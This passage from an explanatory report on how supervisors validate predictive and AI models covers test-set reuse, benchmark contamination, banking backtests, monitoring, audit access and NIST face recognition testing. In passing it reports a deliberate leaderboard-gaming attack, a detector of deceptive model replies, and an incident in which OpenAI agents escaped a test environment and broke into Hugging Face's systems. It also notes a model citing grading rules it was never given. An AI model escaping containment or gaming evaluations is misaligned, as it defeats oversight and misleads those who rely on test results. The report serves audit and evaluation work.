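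The exceptions were contests with very small test sets or a split that was not truly random. One had only 90 public test cases. Another had about 4,000, but they came from seven people. A regulator's test set for a rare disease or a small minority group could easily resemble either of these test sets.

Reusing test cases can also be unfair when only some developers do it. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models on five datasets in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). For each type of model, they tried 30 combinations of settings and picked the best, once by its score on separate validation cases and once by its score on the test cases. Choosing by test score raised the average score by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language dataset.

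When every type of model got this advantage, the same one came first on all five datasets, and only two pairs of close rivals swapped places. When only one type got it, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival. A supervisor comparing two vendors should therefore ask both how they used the test data. Fregonara and colleagues picked settings at random and note that methods that learn from earlier scores could inflate results more.

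### Detailed feedback uses up a test set faster

One explanation for these mild results is that developers mostly react to new records. Lower scores have little effect on what they do next, so little information about the test set leaks out. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when a test reports several criteria. A model that is mediocre overall may still be the best on some combination of them, so many more submissions produce useful feedback.

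With a fixed number of criteria, the test set size needed to keep tracking the best score correctly in the worst case provably grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows, even as slowly as that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

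Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four language-model leaderboards. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question, then combined the rules that had scored well. When the leaderboard showed an overall score only if it set a new record, the program came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in an average of 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard showed separate task scores for each submission, unless an earlier one had done at least as well on every task. These attacks were deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

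Supervisors need results for each site and group to find failures that an average hides, but if they send those results to the developer after every attempt, the developer can tune the model to the test set, which then becomes unreliable sooner. A reasonable compromise is to give detailed feedback on one set of cases and base the final decision on a separate set on which the developer has had no feedback, as Kaggle does.

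### Test questions in the training data

Adaptive overfitting can happen even when the test questions are hidden, because a developer can learn from the scores alone. If the questions are public, they may also end up in a language model's training data, a problem developers call contamination. The model can then recall answers instead of working them out.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how quickly new tests spread through code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of training data. Developers can't detect this problem from the usual training measurements. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that training loss falls and test scores rise whether a model has memorised the test or improved. Telling the two apart requires withheld versions of the questions or a test written after the training data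 were collected.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks.

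The benchmark also had faulty problems that gave an advantage to models that remembered the fixes. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 problems that one of its older models often failed. They found serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct solutions, in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the whole set, so a model that had never seen the fixes might struggle to score much above 84%, while one that remembered them could pass the faulty tests too. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

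*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures contamination in four public base models from Chinese developers. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another test question that was not in the input as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with the correct answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, marking every leaked question as wrong.

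| Model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The ERNIE model fell from first place to last, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 100% to under 4%. It had written out 96% of the test's problems, including one with a spelling mistake from the original.

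The adjusted figures show how much of a score is in doubt, which for the ERNIE model on HumanEval is nearly all of it. They are not estimates of true ability. They could be too low, because they count every leaked problem as wrong, and the ERNIE model might have solved many of those without having seen them. They could also be too high, because a model can benefit from having seen questions that it never recites.

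Rewriting familiar tasks is another check. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 programming tasks but only 68.0% after small changes to their requirements or starting code. In a separate test of 63 tasks, the model mentioned grading rules that were not in its instructions on nine tasks, while its predecessor did so on one.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that contamination can inflate scores without changing how models rank, although the same overlap can help some models more than others. Even if the ranking is unchanged, an inflated score misleads a supervisor who needs to know how often a model is right. The paper also warns that a recent test may still be contaminated.

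### The Basel traffic-light test

Bank regulators have repeated one test on new data since the 1990s. Banks use models to estimate how much they could lose on their trading in a day, and these estimates help determine how much capital they must hold. A bank with an overconfident model would hold too little. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, therefore designed a test that compares the estimates with actual trading results.

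Each day, the model gives a loss limit that the bank's losses should exceed on only 1% of days. If the limit is £10 million and the bank loses £12 million that day, this counts as a breach. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires supervisors to count breaches over 250 trading days, or about a year. Zero to four breaches put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

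A sound model will average 2.5 breaches a year, but the number varies by chance. If *p* is the true probability of a breach on any day, the probability of exactly *k* breaches is

P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a sound model, *p* is 0.01. Adding up the results for zero to four breaches gives 89.2%, so it will leave the green zone 10.8% of the time. If the limit really covers only 97% of days, *p* is 0.03, and the same sum gives 12.8%. The other figures below also follow from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

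| Days the limit really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 99% limit is nearly 25% larger than the 97% limit, according to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which introduced the test.

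No single cut-off works well. If supervisors rejected models only after seven or more breaches, they would wrongly reject 1.4% of sound models, but they would accept 37.5% of those with 97% coverage. The Committee therefore made the response gradual. In the green zone, the capital multiplier is 1.50. From five to nine breaches, it rises from 1.70 to 1.92, and the bank can give the supervisor more information about its model. In the red zone, the multiplier is 2.00, which raises the requirement by a third, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

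More data would make the test much better at distinguishing sound models from faulty ones. Over 1,000 days, the Committee's method for setting the boundary would start the amber zone at 15 breaches. A sound model would leave the green zone about 8% of the time, and a model with 97% coverage would stay in it less than 0.1% of the time. But four years of results would reflect old trading positions and market conditions, and a model that had recently gone wrong could still pass because of three good years.

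The calculation also assumes that a breach on one day does not make a breach the next day more likely, which may well be false in a crisis. If a sound model's breaches always came in runs of five, about once every two years, it would still average 2.5 breaches a year, but it would leave the green zone in about 39% of years instead of 11%.

Multiple testing affects supervisors as well. Even if breaches are independent, a sound model has a 68% chance of leaving the green zone at least once in ten yearly counts. A supervisor with 20 banks, all using sound models, should expect about two of them to leave the green zone each year, so one amber result is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that a model is bad.

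### Monitoring after release

In the Basel test, the bank learns the outcome within a day, but most models can't be checked that quickly. A lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults. In the meantime, it can watch for drift, a change over time in the cases a model receives or in how they relate to the outcome.

A drift alarm compares recent cases with an earlier period. Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI):

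PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 20% of applicants used to get low scores, 60% medium and 20% high, and the shares are now 35%, 50% and 15%. The index is 0.12. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves investigation and one above 0.25 is a major change.

Such an alarm can go off when nothing is wrong. A lender that opens a branch in a poorer area will get more low scores, and those scores may be accurate. The alarm can also miss a real failure. In the earlier recession example, more borrowers defaulted but their recorded details looked the same, so the index would not have moved. Checking whether the predictions still hold requires comparing them with outcomes.

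Waiting for outcomes is costly. If a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and the default rate rises from 5% to 7%, it will suffer 240 extra defaults on the 12,000 loans it makes in a year. Early signs such as missed first payments help, but they may not rise and fall with defaults. The lender also has to compare predicted and actual defaults over the same period. Six months into a two-year loan, most of the borrowers who will default haven't done so yet. If the lender counts them as having repaid, its model will appear to exaggerate the risk.

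Frequent checks bring back the multiple testing problem. A weekly alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of sounding at least once a year even if nothing changes, and staff may learn to ignore it. A stricter alarm is slower to detect real problems. One way to ease this trade-off is a cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations:

S = max(0, previous S + defaults this month − 55)

Here the lender expects 50 defaults a month, allows for five more, and investigates when S reaches 25. If the true average rises to 60, this rule detects the change after about six months of outcomes on average. A rule that triggers only when a single month has more than 70 defaults would take about twelve months and produce more false alarms.

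Monitoring is hardest when people act on a prediction and change the outcome. In the earlier hospital example, staff acted on a model's warnings, and 100 patients had 15 complications instead of the predicted 30. Suppose the hospital wrongly concludes that the model overestimates risk and refits it to the new records. The model now gives similar patients a 15% risk. If staff act only on risks above 20%, they stop treating these patients, and complications rise back to 30 per 100.

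Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. If a bank cuts a customer's credit because a model predicts default, the cut may cause the default and make the model look accurate.

An institution has to at least record what staff did in response to each prediction to separate a model's accuracy from the effect of using it. The clearest comparison comes from withholding the predictions for a random sample of cases. Doing so is hard to defend if a warning could save a life, but a hospital that plans to introduce a model gradually can choose at random which wards get it first and compare outcomes there with outcomes in the wards still waiting.

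### Language models as reviewers

A supervisor with hundreds of validation reports might use language models to review them. This could be cheaper than hiring more analysts, but Pradhan and Goley (2026) found in *Trust, but Don't Verify* that a language model can detect an impossible statistic and still endorse its source.

They showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, one source backed its figure with an impossible statistic. For example, it gave a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when the true width would be about 3.5 points. The researchers then measured how far each model's own estimate moved from the other sources towards this one:

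influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's figure − average of the others)

A value of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and 1 means that it adopted the suspect figure.

When the models reviewed this claim alone, they caught the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of trials, but in the conversation they mostly ignored it. Across all the topics, adding impossible statistics to a source's description of its methods raised the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

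The five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible interval in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they did, they still endorsed the source 48% to 77% of the time. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "something seems off" about the interval but still gave the source significant weight. The source's figure was 49%, while the other estimates averaged about 82%. Sonnet answered 52–55%, an influence of about 0.86.

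Telling the models exactly which statistical checks to make did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the source with impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28, but its reliance on the same source with valid statistics also fell, from 0.68 to 0.50. For some other models, reliance increased. Even when they reviewed claims alone, all six models criticised every valid claim too, so a supervisor could not have used their objections to tell good reports from bad.

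The models in this study are older than today's best models, which may do better, and none was tested on an actual validation report. But a supervisor shouldn't treat approval from several language models as several independent checks, because all six shared this weakness. A short conventional program that compares each interval with its sample size would catch errors like the impossible interval more reliably.

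## How a supervisor can test a model independently

A developer can run every test described so far and report only the results it likes. A supervisor that wants its own evidence needs cases with known outcomes and a way to run the model on them. It may also need other things from the developer, depending on the question it is trying to answer.

### What each level of access allows

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an examiner can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as the probabilities it computes, and white-box access adds all its weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and logs.

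The labels "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" access are not standard. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means having a deployed system's logs and instructions but not the model's weights. A rule that granted "grey-box access" could be read in different ways, so listing the materials the supervisor will receive is safer.

| Material | What an examiner can find out | What remains unknown |
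|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the developer tested a suitable outcome on suitable cases | Whether the reported figures are right |
| Queries | Accuracy, calibration and group differences on the examiner's own cases | Why the model fails, and how it does on other kinds of cases |
| Data and code | Whether the reported figures can be reproduced, and whether there was leakage | How many other versions the developer tried |
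| Development history | How many versions the developer tried, and how often it used the test set | Whether the model works in a new place |

Documents are the easiest evidence to get but the weakest, because errors like the leakage in the civil war studies don't show up in them. Test results also have limits, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats them as one type of evidence alongside logs, monitoring results and development records.

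A supervisor can answer some questions about a model almost entirely by querying it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, built 1,650 small classifiers and trained a second model to estimate each one's fairness gap, the difference between its average outputs for two groups. The second model received between 4 and 100 of a classifier's outputs and, in some versions, the classifier's internal calculations. Except when the second model was very small, providing more outputs cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while providing the internal calculations cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The classifiers had five inputs, so these figures may not apply to commercial models. But the reason for the result probably does, because a fairness gap is calculated from a model's outputs, which therefore already contain the necessary information.

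Internal access helped much more in detecting replies in which a language model was following an instruction to deceive. With 100 transcripts and one layer of the model's internal calculations, the detector had an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. However, a supervisor could not yet rely on such a detector, because even with full access and the most data, its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in its training data.

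Outside regulators usually start with black-box access and need the developer's cooperation or legal powers to get more. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation with tight limits. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not check for themselves how it would behave in similar conditions.

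Developers don't see everything a model does. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests.

Timing also affects what a supervisor can learn. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that the US aviation regulator generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the road safety regulator more often does so near the end. A supervisor that arrives late has to reconstruct the development history from whatever records the developer kept.

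### A government test set for face recognition

The best-known government test set belongs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms on photographs that developers never see. In one-to-one tests, the algorithm decides whether two photos show the same person, and in one-to-many tests, it searches for a person in a gallery of photos. Any organisation in the world can take part for free, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*.

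Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explain the procedure:

1. A developer sends NIST finished software. NIST provides no training images, and the software must not adapt to the test data.
2. NIST runs the software on a few sample images to confirm that it gives the same outputs as on the developer's computers.
3. NIST runs it on the hidden photographs, using its own machines. If the software tries to contact a server, NIST stops all of that developer's tests and deletes its reports.
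4. NIST publishes the results for each algorithm.

Developers can normally submit an algorithm once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune their software to the test data. NIST has since renamed the programme, but its *Face Technology Evaluations* states that the submission procedures have not changed.

The main dataset in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) had 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people. Few developers could assemble comparable data. Current tests include photos from visa-type applications and border crossings.

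An algorithm gives each pair of photos a similarity score and counts them as a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match links two different people, and a miss fails to link two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more misses. To compare false matches in one-to-one matching, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports the lowest and highest false match rates among 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes.

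It also divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If four groups had rates of 1, 1, 1 and 16 per 100,000, the geometric mean would be 2 and the ratio 8. A ratio of 1 would mean that every group had the same rate.

### What the latest face recognition results show

Face recognition has become very accurate under good conditions. In 2019, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches of a 12-million-person gallery (NIST, 2019). Grother (2026) goes further in *Face Recognition*, saying that a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the gallery, the stored photo is not too old, and the image is unaltered and reasonably clear. He adds exceptions, including twins and covered faces.

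Children are much harder to recognise years later. In a gallery of 1.6 million people, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys when their stored photos dated from their early teens and the new photos were taken ten years later. Grother notes that some other algorithms did much better.

Differences in false matches between groups can also be large. Grother shows results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, with the same threshold for everyone. It wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of East European men and 1 in 1,550 pairs of West African men. If *f* is the false match rate and a gallery contains *N* people from the same group as the person searched for, the chance of at least one false match is roughly

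1 − (1 − f)^N

With 1,000 such people in the gallery, the chance for a man who is not in it is about 4% if he is East European and 48% if he is West African. This formula assumes that a search is a series of separate comparisons. Some algorithms work differently, so NIST also tests searches directly.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes an independent test in which algorithms searched for 654,431 people in a gallery of 349,746. Some of the people searched for were not in the gallery. One algorithm produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women.

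Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. If false matches rise in proportion to the number of similar people, the gallery explains a factor of about 3.4 and the algorithm accounts for the remaining factor of about 60. NIST warns that the figures do not apply to other galleries.

The groups are also approximate, because NIST has no detailed data on ethnicity. It uses country of birth instead and leaves out countries with a lot of recent migration between continents, such as the United States and Britain. Other government data can be much narrower. In its iris recognition test, NIST reports that White men make up 68.5% of the data and Black women 1.9%, and it leaves out other races because they are too rare.

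Even an excellent result on such a test does not show that an algorithm is safe in use. Police systems often return a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces. If the suspect is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, so avoiding a mistake depends on the officer who reviews them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors as of March 2026.

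### Sending the model to the data

NIST's method can work for other sensitive data because the developer supplies a copy of its software, so the authority does not have to release its records. For example, a health regulator might want to test a model at 20 hospitals that cannot share patient records. Each hospital could run a sealed copy of the model on its own computers and return only counts, such as how many patients in each group the model flagged and how many of those had the disease. The regulator could use these counts to calculate sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value for each hospital and group. With counts for 20 ranges of predicted risk, the regulator could also check calibration and estimate AUROC closely.

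The regulator would not see the records, so it could not easily tell whether a bad result came from the model or from a hospital that had entered blood pressure in the wrong units. Running the same artificial patients through every copy would at least confirm that the software was working. Very small counts can also reveal who a patient is, but if hospitals withhold every count below ten, the regulator loses information about the small groups that are hardest to check.

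This approach is harder with commercial language models, which usually run only on the developer's servers. The supervisor then has to send its test questions to the developer, which could keep them, so each round may need new questions. Developers may also try to manipulate audits, so the supervisor should confirm that the model it tests is the one people use.

### Giving every bank the same portfolio

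A supervisor sometimes has too few outcomes to test a model against, such as when a bank estimates how much it could lose in a crisis that happens once every few decades. The supervisor can still ask every bank to assess the same investments and check whether their models give similar results.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the European Union, does this every year. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks in 13 countries, all of which have permission to use their own models for trading risk. The exercise works as follows:

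1. The EBA specifies 105 instruments, such as shares, bonds and currency contracts, and combines them into hypothetical portfolios that are identical for every bank.
2. Each bank reports what the instruments are worth. A very unusual value often means that the bank has misunderstood an instrument, and its supervisor can ask it to correct the value.
3. Each bank uses its model to estimate how much it could lose on each portfolio.
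4. The EBA identifies unusual estimates, and national supervisors ask the banks to explain them.

The EBA measures disagreement with the interquartile dispersion:

dispersion = (Q3 − Q1) / (Q3 + Q1)

Q1 is the estimate that a quarter of banks fall below, and Q3 is the estimate that a quarter exceed. If the dispersion is *d*, Q3 is (1 + d) / (1 − d) times Q1. The ratios in the table are approximate because they use this formula with the average dispersion across portfolios.

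| Estimate | Average dispersion | Q3 compared with Q1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk (a loss limit based on recent markets) | 14% | 1.3 times |
| Stressed value at risk (based on a past crisis) | 27% | 1.7 times |
| Incremental risk charge (losses from defaults and downgrades) | 43% | 2.5 times |

Even models that supervisors have approved can give widely different results for identical investments. Some of this variation is legitimate. For example, banks can choose which past crisis to use for stressed value at risk, and their estimates were closer when the EBA compared only banks that had chosen the same period.

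Misunderstandings can also look like differences between models. The average dispersion in the reported values of currency instruments fell from 19% in 2024 to 3% in 2025, mainly because the EBA clarified its instructions.

National supervisors returned assessments of 39 banks. They found no deviation from the benchmarks at 25 and accepted the explanations for deviations at another 12. Of the other two, one had underestimated its capital requirement without justification and one had overestimated it.

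Agreement does not prove that the estimates are right, because all the banks could be making the same mistake. Agreement also depends on market conditions. Dispersion in value at risk was 27% in 2021, which the EBA attributes to volatile markets rather than worse models, so the later fall in dispersion does not prove that the models improved. The hypothetical portfolios are less relevant to smaller banks, whose real investments may be quite different. The EBA will not collect these estimates in 2026, because it expects most of the banks to switch to a standard formula under new capital rules.

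The European Banking Authority's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) shows why it is useful to test banks' models on identical portfolios. Each bank in the exercise estimated probabilities of default for its own borrowers, so a low estimate could mean safe borrowers or an overconfident model. To separate the two, the EBA grouped banks by their average default rates over ten years. Banks with more defaults generally gave higher estimates, but the estimates in different groups overlapped widely. On average, supervisors considered almost half of the estimates adequate, and in several portfolios they found 10% to 13% of estimates too low without justification.

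Giving every bank the same loans to assess would be a cleaner test, but it would probably be much harder to arrange. A bond has a standard description, while each bank's credit model relies on the bank's own records of how customers have behaved.

### Challenger models

A supervisor can also build its own model, called a challenger model, and compare it with the one it is examining. The EBA does something similar when it applies one method to the daily profits and losses that all banks submit to recalculate their value at risk. This reduced the disagreement between banks for most types of investment but did not remove it, so their choice of method explains only part of it.

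Suppose a supervisor fits a simple default model to loans from many banks and runs it on 10,000 of one bank's past borrowers. The two models make the same decision about 9,400 borrowers and different decisions about 600. Only the 600 affect which model is more accurate, because both are right or both are wrong about everyone else:

difference in accuracy = (only the bank's model right − only the challenger right) / all cases

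Suppose the bank's model and a challenger model disagree on 600 of 10,000 cases, and the bank's model is right about 330 of them and the challenger about 270. The bank's model is then right about 60 more cases, which makes it 0.6 percentage points more accurate across the 10,000. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a difference of more than about 48 cases only 5% of the time, so the bank's model is probably slightly better. Where experts have to establish each outcome by hand, checking 600 cases instead of 10,000 saves a lot of work. But checking only those 600 can't establish how accurate either model is overall, since both could be wrong about many of the other 9,400.

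A challenger is most informative when it does well. If a simple model matches a complicated one, the bank has to justify the extra complexity. If the challenger is clearly better, the bank's model is missing something. A challenger that does poorly proves little, because the supervisor may have built it badly. And if the supervisor fits it to the bank's own records, both models could share the same errors from wrong labels and missing applicants.

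### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

In the example above, the bank's choice of model affects the decisions about 600 people but changes overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Predictive multiplicity means that several models perform about equally well but give different answers about the same people. Two models that are each correct for 90% of people can disagree about up to 20% of them if they never make a mistake about the same person.

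It can occur even when every model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a lender has 400 past borrowers, 100 in each of four groups:

| Group | Defaults | Model A (income only) | Model B (payment history only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, good history | 15 | 25% | 10% |
| Low income, poor history | 35 | 25% | 25% |
| High income, good history | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| High income, poor history | 15 | 10% | 25% |

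Model A gives all 200 people on low incomes a 25% risk, and 50 of them default. It gives the other 200 a 10% risk, and 20 of them default. Model B uses payment history instead. It gives a 25% risk to the 200 people with poor histories and a 10% risk to the 200 with good ones, and it is also calibrated. The two models have the same accuracy, AUROC and Brier score. Yet if the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 20%, the models lead to opposite decisions about 200 of the 400 people.

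A larger test set would not help to choose between the models, because they are equally good. In this example, a model that used both variables would give the disputed groups a 15% risk and approve them all. But other models that use a third variable, such as time in the current job, might be just as accurate. Models can also differ just because the developer started fitting them from different random numbers.

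A model's overall accuracy doesn't fully explain why a bank refused someone a loan. A supervisor with the data and code could refit the model 20 times with different random settings, keep the versions that perform about as well as the original, and count the applicants whose decisions differ between versions. The bank could then collect more information about those applicants or review their applications more carefully. Disagreement between versions shows that a decision depended partly on an arbitrary choice, though it doesn't prove that a particular refusal was wrong.

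### Objections to independent testing

Developers often object that an audit would expose trade secrets. This is a serious concern when an examiner wants source code or weights, but a weak reason to refuse a test like NIST's, which treats the software as a black box. Even a black-box test carries some risk, since outsiders can sometimes use queries to learn about a model's design or extract its training data. A supervisor can limit this risk by restricting who sees the outputs. It can also ask for less access, since the fairness results from Goyal and colleagues suggest that an examiner can sometimes compensate with more queries.

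Test data get old, and NIST may not run older algorithms on new datasets, so a product that is still in use might have no result on recent photos. Old software can be far worse. Grother compares two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily, but two from 2014 did not match them at all. A supervisor can add new cases every year, but then a lower score might only mean that the new cases are harder. Running several unchanged older models on both the old and new cases would show how much harder the new ones are.

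Firms can also fairly object to secret tests because the answer key may be wrong. Grother reports that some apparent false matches in a test on 12 million people occur because the same person is in the database under two identities, so a correct match is counted as an error. If failing a test could keep a product off the market, the developer should be allowed to have an independent expert check a sample of the disputed cases. The supervisor could also publish old cases once it stops using them. The EBA's exercise is more open, since banks know what the instruments are and can explain unusual results, although supervisors might accept those explanations too readily.

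Staff shortages may be harder to solve. The EBA's rules for improving credit risk models were mostly due to take effect by January 2022, but banks and supervisors needed more time, and some models were not due to comply until 2026. In 49% of responses to an EBA question about how supervisors had used the latest credit benchmarks, they said they had not used them to identify new underestimates. The EBA explains that supervisors were often already dealing with known ones. More test results are of little use to an authority without time to follow them up. Standard procedures help, because once NIST has built a test, it can run many algorithms through it. Its 2019 study of demographic differences covered nearly 200 algorithms.

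Supervisors can also trust their own tests too much. Suppose nine banks estimate that a portfolio could lose £10 million and a tenth estimates £15 million. The tenth bank's model may be faulty, or that bank may be the only one that has noticed a real risk. A supervisor that treats the typical estimate as correct could push the most accurate bank towards the others' mistake. Comparing estimates with actual losses, as the Basel traffic-light test does, protects against this where losses are frequent enough.

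Buyers can make a similar mistake if they treat a good result in a NIST benchmark as approval, and may then overlook differences between groups or the quality of their own cameras. Grother stresses that the benchmarks are not a certification, but vendors advertise good results. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the latest one-to-many test.

The Basel Committee calculated how often its test would pass a faulty model. Other supervisors could estimate this for their own tests by running deliberately flawed models through them. If a test caught 15 out of 20, the supervisor would estimate that it passes about a quarter of models with similar flaws, though with so few models the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

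## What current rules require

A company that wants to sell an AI medical device in the United States usually has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device works. A US bank can start using a credit model on its own judgment, although an examiner may ask about it later. The European Union's AI Act leaves most of the checking to the company that builds a system, but gives authorities strong rights to inspect it. A US federal agency may not have to defend its model to an outsider unless someone sues.

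The table compares the four regimes. "High-risk" is the AI Act's term for uses such as credit scoring, hiring and decisions about public benefits. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI takes actions such as sending a payment.

| | US banks | US medical devices | EU high-risk AI | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs validation | Important models, except generative and agentic AI | The device, for its intended use | The system, for its intended purpose | The tool, for the decision it supports |
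| Whose data | The bank chooses | The developer's, separate from training data and similar to future patients | The provider's, representative of the people and setting | The agency chooses |
| How often | Usually before first use, then as the bank decides | Before sale and before significant changes | Before sale and after substantial changes, with monitoring in between | Before use, with monitoring afterwards |
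| Who checks | The bank, then possibly an examiner | The FDA | Usually the provider, then possibly an authority | The agency, then possibly a court |
| What follows from failure | Action only if the law is broken or the bank is unsafe | Refusal, recall or court action | Withdrawal from the market and fines | The agency stops using the tool, or a court overturns the decision |

None of these regimes sets a general minimum accuracy or a fixed number of test cases, and none routinely tests models on a hidden government dataset the way NIST does for face recognition.

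### US bank guidance, 2011 to 2026

For 15 years, the main US guidance on bank models was SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. It divided validation into three parts:

1. Conceptual soundness is whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. A reviewer might ask why a default model was fitted only to borrowers with long credit histories.
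2. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.
3. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones.

SR 11-7 also told banks to review each model at least once a year. It generally called for validators who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval.

On 17 April 2026, the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation but gives banks more freedom in how they carry them out. According to the Federal Reserve, the timing and frequency of validation now depend on the model's purpose, how often it changes and what data are available. Validation should normally come before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model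 before validating it if it takes precautions, such as limiting what the model decides. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, which would include many machine-learning models, a bank can instead compare the results with another model's or use methods that show which inputs matter.

The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. When the FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance, it set the threshold at $1 billion. The new guidance may still apply to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does business unusual for a community bank. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

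Lighter expectations for small banks make sense if their models put less money at risk. But small banks, like small hospitals, have fewer outcomes to test their models against, so those models are not necessarily more reliable. Many small banks buy their models from vendors. The guidance says a bank should understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes, but does not oblige the vendor to help.

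### How much the bank decides for itself

Under SR 26-2, a bank should validate a model more thoroughly if it is more "material", which depends on what the model is for and how much business it affects. The bank itself assesses how material a model is and decides how far the model's predictions can differ from actual outcomes before anyone has to act.

Suppose a model gives 5,000 borrowers an average default risk of 2%, so the bank expects 100 defaults, but 130 occur. If the model were right and borrowers defaulted independently, 130 or more defaults would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Defaults are 30% above the forecast, so a bank that investigates at 20% would re-examine the model, while one that waits for 50% would keep using it, and both could say they were following the guidance.

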